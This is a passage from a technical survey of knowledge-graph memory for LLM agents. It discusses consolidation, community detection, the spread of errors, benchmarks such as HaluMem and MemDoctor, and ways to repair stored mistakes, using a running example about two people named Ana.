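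*From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CogMem, a system that avoids this loss by keeping the original events. When CogMem finds at least three events that connect the same person to the same concept within 30 days, a model writes a general fact, such as that Jon has a habit of dancing. The program then adds the period the fact covers and a link to each event. A search can stop at the general fact or follow the links to find a date. In this example, the three March visits would be enough for CogMem to record a habit before the user had mentioned any Italian meal.

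### Finding groups of connected entities

Before a model can summarise a group, a program has to find one. Community detection divides a graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to other nodes. Zep uses label propagation, which has four steps:

1. Give every node its own label.
2. Change each node's label to the one most common among its neighbours, with a rule for ties.
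3. Repeat until the labels stop changing.
4. Treat all nodes with the same label as one community.

In the running example, the sister, Lyon, Porto and the hospital would probably form one community, and the colleague, accounting and the budget another. The user has one edge to each community, through the sister and the budget, so the user's placement depends on the rule for ties.

A model then summarises the members of each community in batches and combines the partial summaries. It also names each community with its main terms, and Zep compares the name's embedding with later questions.

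Repeating all this after every message would take a lot of computation, so when Zep adds a node, it only checks which communities the node's neighbours belong to, puts the node in the most common one and updates that community's summary.

Existing nodes keep their labels, which saves computation but can leave them in outdated communities. Suppose Leo enters the graph through the restaurant visits and joins a community about eating out. In the autumn, Leo starts working at the user's company and gains eight edges to colleagues and projects. A full run would probably move Leo to the work community, but the incremental update doesn't. New nodes connected mainly to Leo then join the eating-out community too. Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledge that the communities gradually diverge from those a full run would produce, so Zep still has to recompute them periodically.

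The user's own node makes this worse. Many new nodes, such as penicillin in the allergy example, are connected only to the user, so they all join the user's community regardless of subject. That community's summary can then become a mix of unrelated facts.

GraphRAG uses the Leiden algorithm instead, which searches for the division with the best score on a measure such as modularity:

Q = Σ [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

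Here m is the number of edges in the graph, L_c is the number inside community c, and d_c is the sum of its nodes' edge counts. The subtracted term is the share of edges that would fall inside the community by chance. The running example has eight connected pairs of nodes. Q is 0.37 if the user is grouped with the colleague and the budget, and 0.30 if the user is grouped with the sister. Choosing the higher Q therefore puts the user with the colleague and the budget, whereas label propagation needs a tie-break to place the user.

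Leiden moves nodes between communities to raise the score, makes sure each community is connected, then treats each one as a single node and repeats the process. This produces layers, with small communities inside larger ones. GraphRAG has a model summarise every community in every layer. To answer a broad question, such as what the main themes of a collection are, the model drafts an answer from each summary in one layer and combines the drafts. This method suits documents that seldom change. In a conversation, one message could alter communities in several layers. Rasmussen and colleagues chose label propagation because it is easier to extend to new nodes.

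### Facts and procedures from the same history

*PlugMem* describes a system that derives both facts and procedures. A model first converts each step of a log into a record

e_t = (o_t, s_t, a_t, r_t, g_t)

which contains the agent's observation, state and action, an assessment of how much the action helped, and the immediate subgoal. From these records, the model extracts self-contained statements and tags each with the concepts it mentions.

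To find procedures, the program cuts the log wherever two successive subgoals have dissimilar embeddings. For each segment, the model writes a goal, called the intent, and a general way to achieve it, called the prescription. It also rates how fully the segment achieved the goal, from 1 to 10. Every statement and prescription links to its source steps. The nodes are whole statements rather than entities joined by labelled relations, so this isn't a memory graph in the narrow sense.

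The following results are for LongMemEval.

| What the answering model received | Tokens read | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 107,000 | 62.4% |
| Text from a flat memory | 3,743 | 63.6% |
| PlugMem's output | 363 | 75.1% |
| PlugMem's output, without extracting knowledge first | 311 | 62.8% |
| PlugMem's output, without condensing it for the question | 9,479 | 72.4% |

Extracting knowledge in advance raised the score by 12 points. A separate step shortened the input: after the question arrives, a model condenses the retrieved text. Without this step, the answering model read more than it did with a flat memory. The condensing model also has to read the retrieved text, so the total input is more than 363 tokens.

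The procedures were tested on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The agent first did one task of each kind and received a few human demonstrations, then attempted other tasks of the same kinds. It completed 58.4% of 149 shopping tasks and 55.2% of 143 tasks on a code-hosting site, compared with 43.6% and 39.2% for the underlying agent without memory. Without the demonstrations it still completed 52.3% and 51.0%, so more than half of the gain came from its own experience. Because the agent had already seen similar tasks, the test doesn't show whether the procedures would help with unfamiliar work.

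Repeatedly condensing experience can also make an agent perform worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved all of a set of ARC-AGI puzzles without memory, but failed 46% of them after condensing their correct solutions into memory. The paper's explanations include grouping attempts with different underlying structures and fitting rules too closely to a narrow range of examples.

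### From facts to a user profile

*RGMem* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a profile of the user in stages. The approach is inspired by a physics technique that describes a system at successively larger scales. A model extracts facts and conclusions from the conversation and attaches them to a graph. The developers define the graph's most general nodes, such as travel, in advance. After three new mentions of a relation, the model updates a summary of that relation. When a general node's evidence score reaches six, the model summarises the node, giving more weight to relation summaries than to single facts. It then updates the broader nodes above it.

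Each general summary has one part for the dominant pattern and another for important exceptions. If a user with dozens of recorded strength-training sessions switches to gentle exercise after a back injury, the summary keeps the fitness habit as the pattern and records the injury as an exception. A summary without separate parts might omit the injury because far more of the records describe training.

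Tian and colleagues tested RGMem on PersonaMem, a set of multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change. With GPT-4o-mini, RGMem scored 63.9%, against 56.8% for Mem0, the next best system. With GPT-4.1, it scored 74.0%, against 65.0% for MemoryOS. On LoCoMo, with GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 86.2%, compared with 79.1% for Zep and 87.5% when the model was given the full conversation.

Removing the layer of relations and summaries lowered the LoCoMo score to 79.9%, while removing the underlying facts lowered it to 56.3%, so the system depended far more on the facts.

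Tian and colleagues also tested replacing the predefined nodes with GraphRAG-style clusters, using a fifth of PersonaMem. Recall of facts hardly changed, but accuracy on the user's latest preference fell from 74.1% to 49.7%. They attribute this drop to clusters that drift as the conversation grows. But the clustered version probably also lacked the separate record of exceptions. That could explain most of the drop, because removing the record alone lowered accuracy to 52.6%.

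### Does aggregation filter out invented facts?

Tian and colleagues argue that their procedure also keeps invented facts out of the profile. In their example, a model extracts five correct facts about a trip to London and invents a sixth, that the user wants a romantic weekend in Paris. Three of the London facts concern the same event, so the model summarises them. Only one fact mentions Paris, and when the model later summarises international travel, it looks for what the evidence has in common and drops Paris. This is one constructed example, so it can't show how often the procedure works.

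The paper also offers a proof for a simplified situation. Suppose a user either has a trait or doesn't, and each of n observations is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. For an odd n, a summary that follows the majority is wrong with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > n/2

where k is the number of wrong observations and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If ε is 10%, the summary is wrong 2.8% of the time with three observations and 0.9% of the time with five.

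The weak point is the assumption of independence. The same model usually extracts every fact with the same prompt, so it may repeat the same mistake. If a false merge attributes the accounting colleague's business trips to the user's sister, each new trip adds support for the false conclusion that the sister travels for work. If a shared cause makes all the observations wrong at once in 5% of cases, the majority will be wrong in at least 5% of cases, however many observations the program collects. Liao and colleagues also warn that this kind of consolidation may amplify recurring biases.

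Counting mentions also can't distinguish an invented detail from a true one that rarely comes up. The user's reaction to penicillin and the invented weekend in Paris each have one mention. RGMem keeps both as facts, and its search covers facts as well as summaries. This keeps the allergy available, but a question about Paris could also retrieve the invention. Tian and colleagues therefore overstate when they write that uncorroborated errors can't reach the text the model receives.

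### Whether abstraction saves space

Suppose a program writes one summary for every g records. A store of n records then becomes n + n/g records if the program keeps the originals, or n/g if it deletes them. The ten restaurant visits become either 11 records with ten provenance links or a single record. If the program keeps the originals and also summarizes the summaries at the same ratio, the total is at most ng/(g − 1), which is about 11% more than n when g is ten.

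Two systems have published counts. The CogMem figure in the last column and the PlugMem figure in the middle one are calculated from them.

| | Before | After, originals kept | After, originals deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten restaurant visits | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| CogMem, all nodes | 3,641 | 4,181 | 3,484 |
| PlugMem, statements | 3,413 | 3,584 | 3,242 |

CogMem's graph of the LoCoMo conversations grew by 14.8% in nodes and 47.4% in edges, mainly because the program added 497 general facts and linked them to the events that support them. With the larger graph, questions that combine several pieces of a conversation took an average of 2.67 search steps instead of 3.42, and their F1 score rose from 43.6 to 48.4.

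Deleting all 697 events after consolidation would have left only 4% fewer nodes than at the start. Most nodes record concepts and people's claims, and consolidation removed almost none of these. The general facts also share many events. If each fact summarises at least three events, the average event supports at least two facts.

In PlugMem's merge test, the number of active statements fell by 5%. But the program only deactivates the statements it merges, so they still take up space. If each of the 171 merges replaced two statements with a new one, the store grew by 171 statements, or 5%.

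Deleting the original records doesn't limit the memory's growth if the number of summaries rises in proportion to the number of records. To stay within a limit, the program would have to merge new records into a fixed number of summaries and then delete the records. RGMem has a fixed set of general topics but keeps the facts below them, and removing those facts lowered its LoCoMo score by 30 points.

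### When a summary must be rebuilt

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between records that depend on a changed fact and records that the change makes wrong. For example, when Ana moves to Porto, a summary that the user has family in France may become false, but a summary that the user knows someone in France remains true if a friend lives in Lyon. In the paper's simulations, only about a quarter of the dependent records needed repair.

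In one experiment, an assistant received 24 facts about invented entities, six of them false, and stored yes-or-no conclusions drawn from the facts. A program later corrected the false facts. The model answered 90.7% of 462 follow-up questions correctly when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, compared with 99.6% when the program removed it.

To find outdated conclusions, a program needs links to some of the facts behind them, but not all. Chae and colleagues call a set of facts a certificate if those facts alone guarantee the conclusion. Seven of the ten restaurant visits were for Vietnamese food, and six are enough for a majority, so any six of those seven form a certificate for the conclusion that most visits were for Vietnamese food. If the program keeps links to six, it has to count again when one of them is corrected, but correcting the seventh can't change the conclusion.

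When a language model linked each conclusion only to the facts that supported it, the links reached about half of the dependent records in the longest chains of reasoning, but 95% to 100% of the outdated records. The same number of randomly chosen links reached about two-thirds of the outdated records. The selective links also reduced recalculations by 44% to 57%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

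These conclusions came from exact rules, unlike a judgement such as "The user likes Vietnamese food." The method also recalculates each conclusion from all the facts it depends on, so it can't work after the program has deleted those facts. The program can then only discard the summary or leave it unchanged.

Current systems often miss such changes. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) points out that Zep invalidates one edge at a time and doesn't re-evaluate the facts that depend on it. Zep's community summaries can also become outdated, because between full refreshes the published method updates them only when a new node arrives. Ana's move to Porto triggers an update if Porto is new to the graph, but if it is already there because a friend lives in the city, the summary may still place Ana in Lyon until the next full refresh.

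*MEME* (2026) is a benchmark for changes that affect other facts, such as a new workplace that alters the user's commute. No memory system tested could handle such changes in its default setup. Most had stored both the change and the dependency but failed to retrieve or use the change. The largest improvement came from having Claude Opus 4.7 write the consequences into the store as messages arrived. This solved only part of the problem and took about 23 times as many tokens as the baseline.

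It probably takes less computation to mark a summary as outdated and rebuild it only when a question needs it. *MemShift* (2026) describes StateMem, a method of this kind that follows stored links to flag dependent records without calling a model. A model recalculates a flagged value at answer time. *PACMI* (2026) also passes changes along dependency links, but its tests supply the links, so they don't show whether a model can record such links correctly from conversation.

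RGMem deliberately delays some updates. In one test, Tian and colleagues gradually changed a user's preferences after turn 763. The profile stayed close to its old state until turn 1,157, then changed substantially over the next 73 turns. Waiting keeps the profile from changing with every passing mood. On a fifth of PersonaMem, RGMem scored 53.7% when it updated after every observation and 65.3% when it waited for three. But one message is enough to establish that Ana has moved or has an allergy, so summaries of such facts should change immediately.

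Deletion can also make a summary out of date. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the program has removed the conversation that supported it. If the user asks the assistant to forget the dinners with Leo, the program also has to remove the preference for Vietnamese food, since the other three meals don't support it.

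## How errors enter the graph and spread

Outdated summaries appear late, but other errors enter at the start, when a program attaches a message to the wrong person. No check catches these errors during summarising or answering.

### One message on the wrong node

On 2 September the graph has two nodes named Ana, one for the user's sister and one for the colleague. The user writes, "Ana moved back to Porto last week," and the matching model picks the colleague, whom the user mentioned more recently. That choice leads to everything else in the table.

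| When | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | attaches the message to the colleague | (Ana from accounting, lives in, Porto) |
| 2 September | looks for facts that the new one contradicts | finds none, so the sister's Lyon edge stays open |
| Next summary | summarises the open facts about the sister | Ana is the user's sister. She lives in Lyon and works at a hospital there. |
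| October | answers "Does my sister still live in France?" | Yes, she lives in Lyon (citing the message of 3 March) |
| After the answer | stores facts from its own reply | a second record, dated October, that the sister lives in Lyon |

Every step after the first works as designed. Even if the search for contradictions returns the sister's Lyon edge, the model has no reason to flag a conflict, since two people can live in different cities. The citation is also genuine, because the user did write in March that Ana had moved to Lyon. Someone who checks it will find that message but not the one that refutes the answer, which is linked to another node.

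The last row applies only to systems that extract facts from the assistant's messages, such as the one by Rusu and colleagues. In these systems, the false record is now newer than the true one, so a rule that prioritises recent information will select the false one.

The first mistake also makes the next one more likely. Choosing the colleague in September was little better than a guess, but it added Porto to the colleague's summary. If the user writes in November, "Ana found a flat in Porto," a model that compares summaries will probably choose the colleague again, because the graph now appears to support that choice.

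### Three edges in a row

Some answers depend on several edges. The chain that leads from the user through Ana and her hospital to Lyon, for example, has three. If each edge is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability

0.95³ ≈ 0.86

A chain of ten such edges would be right only 60% of the time.

The errors are often not independent. One model extracted all three edges from one message with one prompt, so a single misreading can make several of them wrong. The first two edges also share the Ana node, so wrongly merging that node with another affects both. If each edge is 95% reliable, the chain's reliability can be anywhere from 85%, if no two errors ever coincide, to 95%, if all three always do.

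Shared errors therefore make a single chain more reliable than the simple calculation suggests, but make agreement between chains less informative. Suppose a shared cause makes every edge wrong in 4% of cases, and the remaining errors are independent and bring each edge's overall accuracy to 95%. A chain of three edges is then right 93% of the time. But if a program checks its answer against a second three-edge chain exposed to the same cause, both chains are wrong in 4.1% of cases, compared with 2.0% if all errors were independent. The two chains may even give the same wrong answer. RGMem's argument that repeated observations filter out invented facts has the same weakness.

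### Missing facts and missed updates

The calculation covers only wrong edges. A missing edge also breaks the chain, and in *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that missing facts were very common in the conversational systems they tested. Their benchmark has 20 simulated users, with 14,948 reference memories and 3,467 questions. For each user, they generated a profile, a series of life events and then conversations about those events. Eight human annotators checked more than half of the sessions in the medium version and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

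The benchmark has three tasks. In extraction, a system must store the reference memories from each session. In updating, it must change a stored fact when the user reports something new, such as a promotion. In question answering, GPT-4o writes an answer from the memories the system retrieves. GPT-4o also scores all three tasks. These are the results on the medium set, where each user's history averages about 160,000 tokens.

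| System | Memories recalled | Updates correct | Updates missed | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0, with graph | 43.3% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Mem0, without graph | 42.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

Of the five systems whose recall the benchmark could measure, only MemOS exceeded 60%. Developers of MemOS co-wrote the benchmark, so MemOS's lead needs independent confirmation. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* has since reported 73.1% on the same questions for MOSAIC, the graph system it describes, but that figure also comes from the system's developers.

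Mem0's graph made little difference. The gap between 54.7% and 53.0% is 57 questions, which errors in the reference answers or ordinary variation could explain. Both figures predate Mem0's redesign of April 2026.

If a graph captured each fact with 43.3% probability, independently of the others, it would contain all three edges of the chain to Ana's workplace only 8% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because the three facts come from one message and the systems are better at extracting important facts. Giving important memories more weight raises the graph version's recall to 65.5%, but even then only 28% of such chains would be complete.

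A missed extraction also blocks later corrections, because a system can't update a fact it never stored. Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute most missed updates to this. They counted under 2% of updates as wrong for every system, but point out that few cases got far enough for the system to make a wrong change.

The benchmark also tests whether the assistant's own mistakes enter its memory. In the generated conversations, the assistant sometimes mentions a false detail that resembles a true one, and the user doesn't respond to it. Mem0 without its graph kept 57% of these details out of its memory, and MemOS kept out 45%. MemOS stored over four times as many memories as Mem0, which helps explain why it had high recall but let in more of the false details.

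The recall of Mem0's graph version fell to 2.2% on the long set, which adds irrelevant dialogue until each history reaches about a million tokens. The graph version still answered 32.4% of the questions correctly. One likely reason is that nearly a quarter of the questions are about something the user never mentioned, and a system with an almost empty store can correctly answer "I don't know" to those.

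### Planting an error and following it

In HaluMem, systems that extract more tend to answer better, but a comparison of six systems can't establish which failures caused the wrong answers. Jiang, Liao and colleagues intervened in the memory directly in *MemDoctor* (November 2026). Their system stores text records with attached images and keeps earlier versions of each. It has the same stages of writing, updating, retrieving and answering as a knowledge-graph memory, though it isn't a graph.

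With a small model of 4 billion parameters, the system failed 467 of 1,711 questions. For each failure, the researchers replaced the output of one stage with a correct version and checked whether the answer became correct. Of the 394 failures they traced this way, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating, so 62% began before the answer stage. Including the 73 failures they could not trace, about 52% of all failures were shown to begin before that stage.

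They then planted errors in a memory run by a larger model. For questions the system had answered correctly, they had a model rewrite the supporting records, either omitting the needed fact or replacing it with a plausible wrong value. The program replayed the rest of the conversation, including all later merges, and asked each question again.

A wrong answer after such a replay may have another cause than the planted error, because any change to a record alters the input to later model calls and the model's output also varies by chance. Jiang and colleagues therefore made a control edit for each case, reversing the order of the sentences in the same records without changing any facts. They kept a sentence that began with a word such as "She" or "Then" after the one before it, so that its meaning didn't change. If a record had only one sentence, they put "Noted:" in front of it. They then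 replayed the conversation with the control edit and attributed only the difference in failures between the two replays to the planted error.

| Planted error | Cases | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control edit | Wrong answers that quote the altered record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 133 | 45% | 2% | 97% |
| Missing fact | 130 | 28% | 3% | 62% |

Altering records to give a wrong value raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 53). The experiment accepted only edits that led the system to the wrong value when it read the altered records alone, so an average extraction error may do less harm. When the answer was wrong, the model nearly always quoted a record that supported it, so a supporting citation does not guarantee that an answer is correct.

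A planted wrong value raised failures by 68 points when no other record or image contained the fact, but by only 10 when another did. A memory graph can remove the protection that other records provide when it merges duplicates. If the user mentions on five occasions that Ana works at a hospital, a flat memory stores five passages, and a mistake in one leaves four correct. A graph that recognises the repetition stores one edge, and a mistake in that edge may leave nothing to contradict it.

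Keeping a provenance link to each of the five messages restores much of the protection if the program follows those links. *H-Mem* links entities and relations to the original text so that it can verify them before answering. In the running example, however, this check would find the March message and confirm that Ana lives in Lyon. The program would catch the error only if it also searched for later messages about any Ana.

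### Repair without knowing that the answer is wrong

MemDoctor also tries to repair the memory after every answer. The same model that built the memory lists up to four facts needed to answer the question and looks for them in the retrieved records. If one is missing, it searches lower-ranked records, then earlier versions of the records. If no version contains the fact, or every version has it wrong, the program rewrites the record from the original conversation. The program accepts the model's diagnosis only if the evidence the model cites is in memory. A related system, MemTrace, uses a stronger model for the diagnosis and gives it the correct answer.

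The version history can recover a fact that an update dropped, but it doesn't help with a value that was wrong from the start. Without feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases with planted wrong values, because the record appeared to support the answer, as it would for Ana's home in Lyon.

On the 1,711 questions, the procedure corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers and turned 44 of the 1,244 correct ones into wrong ones. This raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6% but required extra model calls for every question. The program discarded each repair before the next question, so the test doesn't show whether accumulated repairs would improve the memory or introduce new errors.

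An outside signal that an answer is wrong helps the model correct it. In a separate test on 247 failures caused by planted errors, the program gave the model this signal and allowed up to five rounds. The model identified the faulty stage in 67% of cases and recovered the right answer in 62%. Users can provide the same kind of signal by objecting to a wrong answer, but only if they notice the mistake.

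### Checking facts before they enter

Checking new facts as they are written to the graph is meant to stop errors before anything depends on them. MOSAIC uses a language model to check whether a new fact contradicts any of the most similar existing nodes in numbers, meaning or logic. If it does, MOSAIC can change the old record, reject the new one, or flag both for a person to review.

To test MOSAIC, its developers planted 50 conflicts in clinical guidelines on high blood pressure. MOSAIC detected 66% of them, while the best competing system detected 14%. Guidelines are a favourable case because, unlike most conversations, they consist of explicit recommendations with exact numbers and have an authoritative version.

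In the running example, MOSAIC's search might return the sister's Lyon record as similar to the new record about Porto. The program could then flag the pair, and a person could assign the message to the right Ana. But the program might equally flag the records of two people named Ana who live in different cities. If the false record is already in the store, a program that rejects new facts when the existing evidence seems stronger could reject the correct record about Porto, because two records, one of them the assistant's own reply, place the sister in Lyon.

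### Agents that repeat their own mistakes

When agents store their past attempts, a bad attempt can also become a model for the next one. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on networks. Each agent retrieved the past tasks most similar to the new one as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the earlier output, whether or not the earlier output was right.

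The agents started from a small set of examples and added their own attempts to it under one of four rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which they succeeded.

| Attempts added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that match the correct result | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

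Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was negligible on network attacks. Strict selection did best, but it relied on correct results that a working agent usually doesn't have. Storing only what the language model approved helped a great deal with hospital records, but the driving agent did slightly worse with it than with nothing added.

Xiong and colleagues measured how much the errors in memory mattered by giving the driving agent the same retrieved tasks with correct paths in place of its own. The agent did better immediately, and when it had been storing everything, or everything the language model approved, the gap between using correct paths and using its own widened as it worked through more tasks. With strict selection the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent using its own paths slightly outperformed the version with correct paths.

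Deleting records that had often led to poor results raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict evaluator, but lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% with the language model as evaluator. A weak evaluator can therefore do harm both by admitting bad records and by deleting good ones.

### When a faulty rule returns

Deleting a faulty rule may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. For example, a shopping agent might infer from one lucky purchase that the first search result is always the cheapest. It stores the rule, retrieves it for later tasks and buys the first result. Its logs now contain many purchases of first results, some of them successful. If someone deletes the rule, the agent finds the same pattern when it next looks for lessons in its logs, and writes the rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, October 2026) calls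 this loop error reproduction.

The researchers compared four memory designs on household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments, using three language models. Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted new tasks with the memory frozen. The table gives the average success rate across the nine combinations of model and task set.

| Design | What the agent keeps | Success |
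|---|---|---|
| Trajectory memory | logs of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Abstraction memory | rules and summaries inferred from the logs | 49.0% |
| Joint memory | both | 49.3% |
| Anti-Persistence | logs only, with temporary guidance written for each task | 59.9% |

Under Anti-Persistence, the agent retrieves relevant logs and may have a model derive guidance from them for the current task, then discards that guidance afterwards. A selector also uses past results to choose between raw logs and three kinds of guidance, so the higher score doesn't come only from discarding.

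Another test better isolates the effect of discarding guidance by comparing agents that discarded it with agents that stored it for later retrieval. With Llama-4-Scout, the weaker of the two models tested, discarding raised success on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it raised success only from 92.7% to 96.0%. On shopping tasks, the gains were 12.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. Agents that stored the guidance did worse in all four cases, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the model and the task.

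The evidence that errors lead to new errors is much weaker. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. They then checked whether new rules derived from logs produced under a flagged rule were flagged more often than other new rules. They were in most of the six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve some rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both those rules and any new ones derived from the same tasks look harmful. The paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group or how uncertain the rates are, and it calls the result descriptive.

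A small experiment with planted rules doesn't settle the question either. On 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with useful ones and 20% with wrong ones. The difference between no rules and wrong rules is a single task. The experiment also didn't test whether the agent would derive the wrong rules again from its own logs.

Discarding guidance prevents the agent from retrieving a bad rule directly, but the actions that the rule caused remain in the logs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou acknowledge that errors can still return this way. Discarding guidance also removes reliable rules that would have been useful again.

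### What a graph adds to the problem

Several of the systems tested in these studies use graphs, including MOSAIC, Zep and Mem0's graph version. MemDoctor's main experiments use text records, and the agents in the two studies of repeated experience store logs or rules. Models' tendency to trust what they retrieve should carry over to a graph, since the answering model reads text in either case, but the effects may differ in size. None of the studies planted the same errors in a graph and in a flat memory, so the differences described here are inferred from how graphs work and haven't been measured.

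A false merge does more damage in a graph than a single wrong sentence does in a flat memory. If an agent wrongly merges the node for the user's sister, which has 20 edges, with the node for a colleague, which has 10, all 30 edges are in doubt. The merge also creates chains of edges that no message supports, such as one from the sister to the company budget.

An error about a highly connected node can affect searches for everything linked to it. Suppose the model wrongly records that Lyon is in Italy. If the graph contains 100 of the user's friends who live in Lyon, a search for friends in France will miss all of them, even though their own records are correct. In a flat memory, the false sentence about Lyon matters only when a search returns it. The graph also makes the error easy to repair, because correcting that one edge fixes the search for all 100 friends.

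Search along edges can also bring in irrelevant facts. *EdgeMem* (2026) reports an audit of 27 failures in existing memory systems, where one recurring cause was noise from following links from the first results. But noise alone may do little harm. When Jiang and colleagues pushed two similar but irrelevant records to the top of the results in 320 cases, the system failed 8% of the time, as often as with two dissimilar ones. Facts about the wrong person are more dangerous because they compete with the right answer.

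A wrong edge can also invalidate a correct one. Suppose the sister's node correctly places her in Porto, and the user writes in November, "Ana moved to Lille," meaning the colleague. If the program attaches this to the sister, it adds a false edge to Lille and closes the correct edge to Porto. A search for current facts in a graph with invalidation then returns only Lille, whereas a store that keeps every statement would still return Porto as a possible current home. Someone can reopen the Porto edge, but in Zep they may also have to restore its original sentence.

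Deletion can make an error permanent. *EdgeMem* describes a failure in which a system called CAM wrote a summary that left out a key fact, then pruned the record that contained it, so no later search could recover the fact. *PlugMem* avoids this when it merges two statements by deactivating the originals but keeping them available for comparison.

Anti-Persistence suggests a similar precaution for summaries. A program could write Ana's summary from her current edges when it's needed to answer a question, then discard it. Later summaries would then use any corrected edges. But each new summary would take another model call and would still repeat any errors in the edges.

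### Undoing a stored error

Suppose the user sees the wrong answer in October and replies, "No, my sister's in Porto now." The program adds Porto to the sister's node and closes the Lyon edge. The next answer will be right, but the graph still lists the colleague as living in Porto. It also records the sister's stay in Lyon as ending in October instead of late August, because the program dates the move from the correction.

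Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of incomplete repair in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Their method requires the agent to log which memories and tool results it used for each claim, plan, action and new memory. These links form a dependency graph, separate from any graph of entities. Once someone identifies a faulty memory, the program deletes it and follows the links to everything it influenced. It keeps steps that have other support and redoes any others that affect the answer.

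The evaluation used 150 constructed cases from shopping, travel and customer support. The faults included records belonging to another user (similar to the confusion between the two Anas), outdated records, corrupted summaries and planted false values. The two measures were how often each method produced the right answer and how often, after a right answer, the failure came back when the agent received the same request again.

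| Repair | Right answer | Failure returned | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| A language model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links, redo what affects the answer | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Following the links gave the most correct answers, but the failure returned in about a quarter of them. Most of these repeat failures involved outdated records. Redoing nearly every step prevented most repeat failures but took about four times as many model calls.

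The experiment provides less evidence on cleaning up summaries and other derived memories. The program examined 143 that might have inherited a fault and deactivated none, keeping 141 because they had other support. One trusted source was enough, even if it supported only part of the content. By that rule, the summary "Ana lives in Lyon and works at a hospital there" could survive because the hospital job has its own support. Chae and colleagues criticise this check because it leaves a conclusion unrepaired when the conclusion needed all of its sources and only one remains sound.

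The paper's own simulations also show that early correction matters. As the delay before a correction grew from 2 steps to 20, more conclusions formed on top of the false fact, and correcting the fact alone did increasingly worse than a full repair. The paper also confirms that the content of an outdated conclusion causes the harm, not the extra text. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1% accuracy, almost the same as removing it.

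A full repair of the September error takes five steps:

1. Move the Porto edge from the colleague to the sister, with its original date of 26 August.
2. Close the sister's Lyon edge on that date.
3. Rebuild the summaries of both women and of any group they belong to.
4. Remove the record that came from the assistant's October answer.
5. Reconsider every later message that the program assigned to the colleague because her node mentioned Porto.

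Links from facts to messages are enough to find the first four. The fifth is harder to find, because the links show that a fact about the colleague came from the November message about a flat in Porto, but not why the program chose her. To find such decisions, the program must also log which summaries and facts the matching model read each time it identified a person.

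## What a person can learn by inspecting the graph

After the wrong answer in October, a developer might open the graph to find out what happened. The graph can help answer five questions, but each answer also depends on something the triples don't contain.

| Question | What the graph shows | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| What is stored? | entities, relations and dates | the messages, embeddings and summaries |
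| Where did it come from? | links from facts to messages | the messages, and a log of how the program matched names to nodes |
| Is it true? | whether another edge conflicts with it | the user, or another outside source |
| Did it affect this answer? | whether a search could have reached it | the text the model received, and a rerun without the record |
| What has the program deleted? | only facts it invalidated and kept | a deletion log |

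### From an answer back to a message

Suppose the system had worked and answered, "No, she has lived in Porto since late August." A person could check this by tracing the answer to the edge (Ana, lives in, Porto), then following the edge's provenance link to the message of 2 September. The graph does not link answers to edges, so the answering model has to cite the edge, or the program has to log the text the model received.

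Rasmussen and colleagues index Zep's links in both directions, so a person can also start from a message and list the facts that came from it. If the user explains that the March message was a line from a novel, a developer can find all four edges it produced. But the paper leaves testing these links to future work, so we don't know how often a link leads to the right message or whether anyone benefits from following it.

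In the faulty case, the Lyon edge links only to the March message, but the developer can find the message about Porto by searching everything the user wrote after March for "Ana".

Every edge in a chain can also have a source when no source states the conclusion drawn from the chain. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical question-answering system that stores a document name and passage number with each triple. In the paper's example, two triples from different articles together connect underdeveloped lungs to a shortage of amniotic fluid. A reader who checks both articles may not find that connection in either.

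### Where reading stops helping

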